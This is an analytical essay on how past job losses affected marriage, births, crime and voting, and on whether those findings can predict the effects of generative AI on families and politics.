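Political violence is rarer than ordinary crime and harder to study. *Climate of Hate* reports that far-right votes and right-wing hate crimes in Germany are correlated with similar factors, and describes unemployment as a well-established correlate of the votes. Research on the 1930s suggests that unemployed voters do not always move to the right. Unemployed Germans in 1932 tended to vote for extreme parties, including both the Communists and the Nazis. One later analysis found this pattern in the elections of 1932 and 1933 but not in 1930, and suggested that local circumstances mattered.

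### The claim that unmarried men cause unrest

A popular argument holds that job losses lead to unrest because men without work can't find wives, and large numbers of unmarried men become violent or rebel. The best-known version is Valerie Hudson and Andrea den Boer's 2004 book *Bare Branches*, which argued that surplus men in China and India threatened stability at home and peace abroad.

The main statistical support is a study of China by Lena Edlund, Hongbin Li, Junjian Yi and Junsen Zhang. Many more boys than girls were born there after the one-child policy began in 1979. The economists compared provinces over time and found that a 1% rise in the number of men per woman among people aged 16 to 25 went with a 3.4% rise in crime. At that rate, an increase from 105 to 110 men per 100 women would go with a rise in crime of about 16%. The economists estimated that the imbalance might explain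 about a seventh of the increase in Chinese crime.

That result can't simply be applied to men who stay single because they lost their jobs. In China there were too few women of the same age, so some men could not marry no matter how much they earned. When a factory closes in Ohio, the number of women stays about the same, and each man who remains single usually leaves a woman single too. Many of these unmarried men and women still have partners or children. The Chinese study also measured crime, mostly theft and similar offences, rather than rebellion.

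Ryan Schacht and colleagues found the opposite of the Chinese pattern in the United States, where violent crime was higher in counties with fewer men relative to women. Some of this may be because crime removes men from a county through prison and early death. But the finding still counts against the idea that a surplus of men leads to violence everywhere.

Marriage seems to reduce crime among men at high risk of offending. Robert Sampson, John Laub and Christopher Wimer followed American men who had been in trouble as boys, and estimated that a man's odds of committing a crime were about 35% lower when he was married than when he wasn't. Men may marry when they are already settling down, so the true effect could be smaller.

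Even if we accept the 35% and apply it to all young men, the effect of job losses on crime through marriage would be small. A unit male-industry shock reduced the share of young women who were married by 3.6 percentage points, from a starting level of 53.1%. If the share of married young men fell by as much, and married men committed 35% fewer crimes than unmarried ones, then:

crime before = 0.531 × 0.65 + 0.469 × 1 = 0.814

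crime after = 0.495 × 0.65 + 0.505 × 1 = 0.827

Crime by young men would rise by about 1.5%. The national trend also casts doubt on a strong link between marriage and crime. Between 1990 and 2014 the share of young American women who were married fell by 16.7 points, while the violent crime rate fell by about half. Other changes reduced crime, and it might have fallen further if more people had married, but violent crime didn't rise despite the large increase in the number of single men.

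### Men's and women's views of AI

Researchers know much less about the political effects of generative AI, partly because the job losses measured so far are small and recent. The nearest evidence is about earlier office technology. Petrova and colleagues cite research finding that digitalisation, like robots, moved people towards right-leaning preferences. The finding that workers at risk of automation vote against the government suggests a different response, which would hurt whichever party was in office when the jobs were lost.

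Women seem to be more sceptical of AI than men. Adkins reports that they expressed more negative views of it in a Morgan Stanley poll released in September 2026. This fits the British survey in which worries about mental health and the environment were associated with a wider gap between men's and women's use of AI. But those worries aren't about jobs, so women's scepticism isn't necessarily a reaction to their jobs' exposure to AI.

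It is also unclear how scepticism would affect votes. European voters who feared imports could choose parties that promised tariffs, but voters who fear AI may not yet find a party with an equally clear promise. Scepticism matters less at an election if the main parties have similar AI policies, or if voters care more about prices or healthcare. Women are less likely than men to vote for the radical right, so women who lose office jobs to AI may not turn to the parties that gained most from the loss of factory work.

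## How far these episodes apply to generative AI

No published study appears to have measured whether exposure to generative AI affects marriage or births. The nearest research covers the years before ChatGPT. Matysiak and colleagues ended their study of robots in Sweden in 2017, partly to keep newer AI out of the results. Matysiak and Perdoch Sladka (2025), in *Automation, the Changing Task Content of Jobs, and Marital Plans in Czechia*, surveyed the marriage plans of 1,345 Czechs between 2015 and 2019 and found that routine, easily automated work was linked to those plans differently for men and women. Any estimate for AI therefore has to be based on earlier job losses. The American trade estimates are the best ones to use because they separate the loss of men's jobs from the loss of women's.

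### The mix of jobs lost

The earlier formula for Chinese imports, based on the estimates by Autor and colleagues, also works for other mixes of jobs. For a unit shock in which men hold 30% of the lost jobs, it gives this change in the married share, in percentage points:

0.30 × (−3.57) + 0.70 × 2.03 = +0.35

The table applies the formula, and its equivalent for births, to groups of American jobs that men and women hold in different proportions.

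| Men's share of the shock | Jobs with roughly that mix | Married share, points | Births per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Software development | −2.45 | −3.3 |
| 60% | Jobs exposed to Chinese imports | −1.33 | −2.0 |
| 50% | The most exposed fifth of jobs | −0.77 | −1.3 |
| 40% | Professional work as a whole | −0.21 | −0.7 |
| 30% | Office and administrative support | +0.35 | 0.0 |
| 14% | Exposed jobs whose holders could cope least with losing them | +1.25 | +1.1 |

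The formula predicts no change in marriage when men hold about 36% of the lost jobs, and no change in births when they hold about 30%. An AI shock could fall on either side of these points. If AI mainly eliminated clerical jobs, the formula would predict slightly more marriage than without the shock, and if it mainly eliminated programming jobs, clearly less.

These figures show only the direction and relative size of the effects, and they are not a forecast. They describe a one-point rise in import exposure, and nobody knows how much exposure to AI would be equivalent. The gain of 0.35 points is too small to distinguish from zero, and moving each estimate by one standard error could put the break-even point for marriage anywhere between 26% and 47%. The formula also overstates the measured effect of the China shock on marriage by 0.38 points, which is more than the predicted gain from losing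 office jobs.

The formula also assumes that AI would change men's and women's relative positions in the same way imports did. Female-industry shocks raised men's employment rate relative to women's by 2.17 percentage points and widened the gap in median annual earnings by $2,400. An AI shock that closed junior vacancies, or only slowed women's pay rises, might change relative earnings much less. Men also gained some factory jobs in the towns where women lost them, and there is no obvious reason to expect similar gains for men when software replaces clerks.

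### Where exposed workers live

Chinese imports did most of their damage in particular factory towns, whereas exposure to AI varies less from place to place. Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* used the 2023 task ratings to estimate the share of workers who could have at least half their tasks affected by AI. The share was 43% in San Jose, 31% in Las Vegas, 35% across metropolitan areas and 30% elsewhere. Exposure is therefore higher in metropolitan areas, the reverse of earlier automation, which affected small, less educated towns most.

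Clerical workers with few means of getting through a job loss live in different places from software developers. Manning and colleagues found that jobs with high exposure to AI, held by workers with little capacity to adapt, make up between 2.4% and 6.9% of employment in American metropolitan areas. The shares are highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois. Exposed workers who are well placed to adapt are concentrated in San Jose and Seattle. Going by the trade estimates, AI could raise marriage slightly in Springfield and reduce it in San Jose, with little change in the national average.

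An even spread of at-risk jobs across places makes the effects of AI harder to measure. If AI eliminated a third of the clerical jobs at risk everywhere, the hardest-hit metropolitan area would lose 2.3% of its jobs and the least affected 0.8%. Comparing the two would show the effect of the 1.5-point difference but miss the effect of the 0.8% loss common to both. Exposed places also tend to have more graduates, who often marry later regardless of AI.

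*Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), from Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, goes further and projects job losses. It puts 9.3 million American jobs at risk over two to five years, with a range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million depending on how fast employers adopt AI. Durham–Chapel Hill, Boulder, Ithaca, Madison and Ann Arbor are among the 25 cities at highest risk. The projection leaves out jobs that AI creates, and there may be many of these in the same cities. A laid-off analyst in Boulder also probably has more employers to try than a furniture worker had in a town with one large factory.

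Places exposed to AI also differ politically from the factory towns. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), in *The political geography of AI exposure*, measured exposure from actual use of Claude and found that 62 of the 100 most exposed counties voted Democratic in 2024. They attribute this to the kinds of jobs and workers in those counties and don't claim that AI changed anyone's vote. A swing of a few points would not change the winner in many of these places. But the swing states Arizona and Georgia are among the 15 most exposed states, so AI job losses could still affect a close national election.

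Exposure varies much more between countries. Murugan and colleagues put Luxembourg's average exposure at 0.37 and Burundi's at 0.14. Job losses in an exposed country could also affect families elsewhere by reducing the money that migrants send home. Remittances from Russia, for example, equal 37% of Tajikistan's GDP. But if Tajik migrants mostly do manual work, their jobs are less exposed than Russia's average suggests.

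### Younger and better-educated workers

The slowdown in entry-level hiring since 2022 has affected people in their early twenties, most of whom haven't married yet. Studies of layoffs followed people who already had jobs, so they are a poor guide to what happens to people who never get a first job. The young women who came after the telephone operators are a closer match. They mostly found other work, and their marriage rates hardly changed. In the China shock, a rise in study offset almost all of the fall in young women's employment. If young women respond to AI in the same way, they may marry later because they spend longer in education, even though the trade estimates predict more marriage.

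If women marry later, it can look like a large decline in marriage. Suppose eight in ten women marry between the ages of 18 and 39, spread over those years, and each marries one year later than she would have. Ignoring divorce, the married share of women aged 18 to 39 would fall by about 3.6 percentage points (0.8 ÷ 22 years of age), although no more women would stay single for life. That is as large as the estimated effect of a unit male-industry shock. Figures on AI and marriage will therefore be hard to interpret until today's graduates reach their thirties.

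Workers exposed to generative AI also differ from the factory workers in education. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) combined records of Claude use with census data and found higher exposure in jobs that require more education and pay more, so evidence from less educated workers may not apply. Matysiak and colleagues describe a German study in which people in more cognitively demanding jobs were more likely to become parents. AI could strengthen that advantage by making these workers more productive, or remove it by doing the demanding part of their jobs.

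The trade estimates probably apply best to women in clerical jobs without degrees, whose education and pay are closer to those of factory workers. The match is imperfect even for them, because births among Danish clerks didn't detectably change after import competition.

### Couples and second incomes

When both partners hold exposed jobs, AI could cut their joint income without changing their relative pay. No study seems to have measured how often both partners hold such jobs. *Men's Labor-Market Decline and the Rising Correlation between Spouses' Earnings* (Shen, 2026) offers indirect evidence from 722 American commuting zones between 1960 and 2019. High-earning men have become more likely to be married to high-earning women, and low-earning men to low-earning women. Exposure to AI tends to rise with pay, so partners' exposure has probably become more alike too. But partners with similar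 pay can still differ in exposure, as when a well-paid electrician is married to a well-paid accountant.

The effect of such pairing is easiest to see in an example. Suppose 40% of husbands and 40% of wives hold exposed jobs, and one exposed worker in ten loses the job:

| How couples pair up | Couples losing at least one job | Couples losing both |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.8% | 0.16% |
| Exposed only with exposed | 7.6% | 0.40% |

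When partners have similar jobs, the number of couples affected barely changes, but the number who lose both incomes more than doubles. Few couples lose both incomes in either case, so this similarity would matter more for hardship in those families than for national marriage rates, unless job losses were much larger.

Families' growing dependence on women's pay is a bigger problem for the trade estimates, which cover 1990 to 2014. Shen found that where men's work deteriorated, mothers married to higher-earning men worked longer hours, while mothers married to lower-earning men barely increased theirs. Shen also cites a study of 31 European countries in which a mother's existing job did more to cushion a fall in the father's earnings than a job she took afterwards. A secretary's job therefore helps protect her family if her husband, a truck driver, loses his. Losing such a job could make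 a couple less willing to marry or have a child, as the pooled-income explanation predicts.

If men held 30% of the lost jobs, the predicted rise in marriage would disappear once the effect of women's job losses fell by only about a quarter, from 2.03 to 1.53. A larger fall would turn the rise into a decline.

### Speed and robots

Dial telephones and Chinese imports both spread over decades, which gave employers time to shrink many occupations by not replacing people who left. AI may spread faster and cause a larger number of established workers to lose their jobs. If so, estimates based on slow changes could understate the harm.

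AI may also reach men's manual jobs through robots, especially in richer countries, where Garg and colleagues found factory work more exposed to automation. In the United States, men hold about three-quarters of jobs in production and transport. If AI first eliminated office jobs, 30% of them held by men, and then some of these manual jobs, the predicted rise in marriage would disappear once manual jobs made up about one in seven of the losses:

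0.30 × (6 ÷ 7) + 0.75 × (1 ÷ 7) = 0.36

A small amount of automation in warehouses and factories could reverse the effect, even if most of the lost jobs were still in offices.

### Working hours, remote work and housework

AI could affect births without eliminating any jobs. Adserà's debate essay *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (2025) describes four ways AI at work and at home could do this.

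AI may change women's pay relative to men's, depending on whether it replaces or helps the workers in each job. Adserà argues that the decline of clerical work has already made it harder for women with mid-level education to combine a stable job with a family. By that argument, births would fall if AI replaced clerks. This prediction fits the Austrian evidence on white-collar women better than the American evidence on factory jobs.

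AI may also make remote work more common. Parents could gain flexibility, but employers that use software to monitor staff and schedule shifts could also make demands on them at any hour. *Remote Work and Women's Labor Supply* (2025) studies American couples with children from 2013 to 2024. After the pandemic, wives whose husbands' occupations had shifted towards remote work earned about 5% more and worked about half an hour longer each week. This suggests that a father's presence at home can help a mother's career. Her higher earnings could help pay for another child, but they could also make time off more expensive.

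Adserà cites research by Jiang and colleagues which suggests that workers whose jobs AI complements may work longer hours, partly because they produce more per hour and partly because employers can monitor them more closely. A teacher or manager whose job is safe could therefore still have less time for children. Governments might, however, respond to AI by shortening the working week, which would give parents more time.

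AI could reduce housework, which falls mostly on women. Adserà reports a survey in which 65 AI experts in Japan and the UK estimated that machines could do 39% of domestic work within ten years, including 44% of housework but only 28% of caring for people. A baby adds mostly to the caring, so automation would probably help parents less than the 39% average suggests.

Appliances that reduce housework could make a child easier to manage, but they could also weaken one reason to marry. In the earlier example, marriage was worth $200 a week to Ann and Ben because she took over 20 hours of his housework. If machines did 44% of that work, she would take over only 11.2 hours, and the gain would fall to $112.

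Adserà also describes effects of AI that don't come through jobs. AI may improve fertility treatment, but mostly for couples who can afford it. Dating apps may pair people with similar education more often, which would concentrate secure incomes in fewer households. Social media feeds may influence when people think they should have children. Comparing towns by how exposed their jobs are to AI would miss most of these effects, and Adserà doesn't estimate the size of any of them.

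### What people do with time saved at home

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, tested whether chatbots save time at home, using web browsing records from home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Households that take up ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers predicted use from each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that had spent more time on sites whose functions a chatbot could perform were more likely to use ChatGPT later.

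Using ChatGPT did not change the time households spent on productive tasks online, such as education and job searches, but leisure browsing rose by about 150 log points, or more than fourfold. Households mostly used ChatGPT alongside productive tasks, so the researchers conclude that it made those tasks quicker and that people spent the time saved on leisure. Their model implies that productive tasks online became 76% to 176% more efficient.

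These estimates rely on a small difference in ChatGPT use, because one standard deviation more exposure raised the share of households that had used it by only 2.5 percentage points. The method divides by that figure, which multiplies by 40 any remaining difference between the households that ChatGPT did not cause. For instance, families who used education sites heavily during the pandemic might have returned to entertainment sites even without ChatGPT, although the researchers controlled for the broad mix of sites each household visited.

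The records also leave out phone use, cooking, cleaning and childcare, and they describe households rather than individuals, so they can't show whether ChatGPT saved time for mothers or fathers, or whether either spent more time with their children. For single people, more leisure online might reduce marriage, if the evidence linking mobile internet to lower marriage rates is right.
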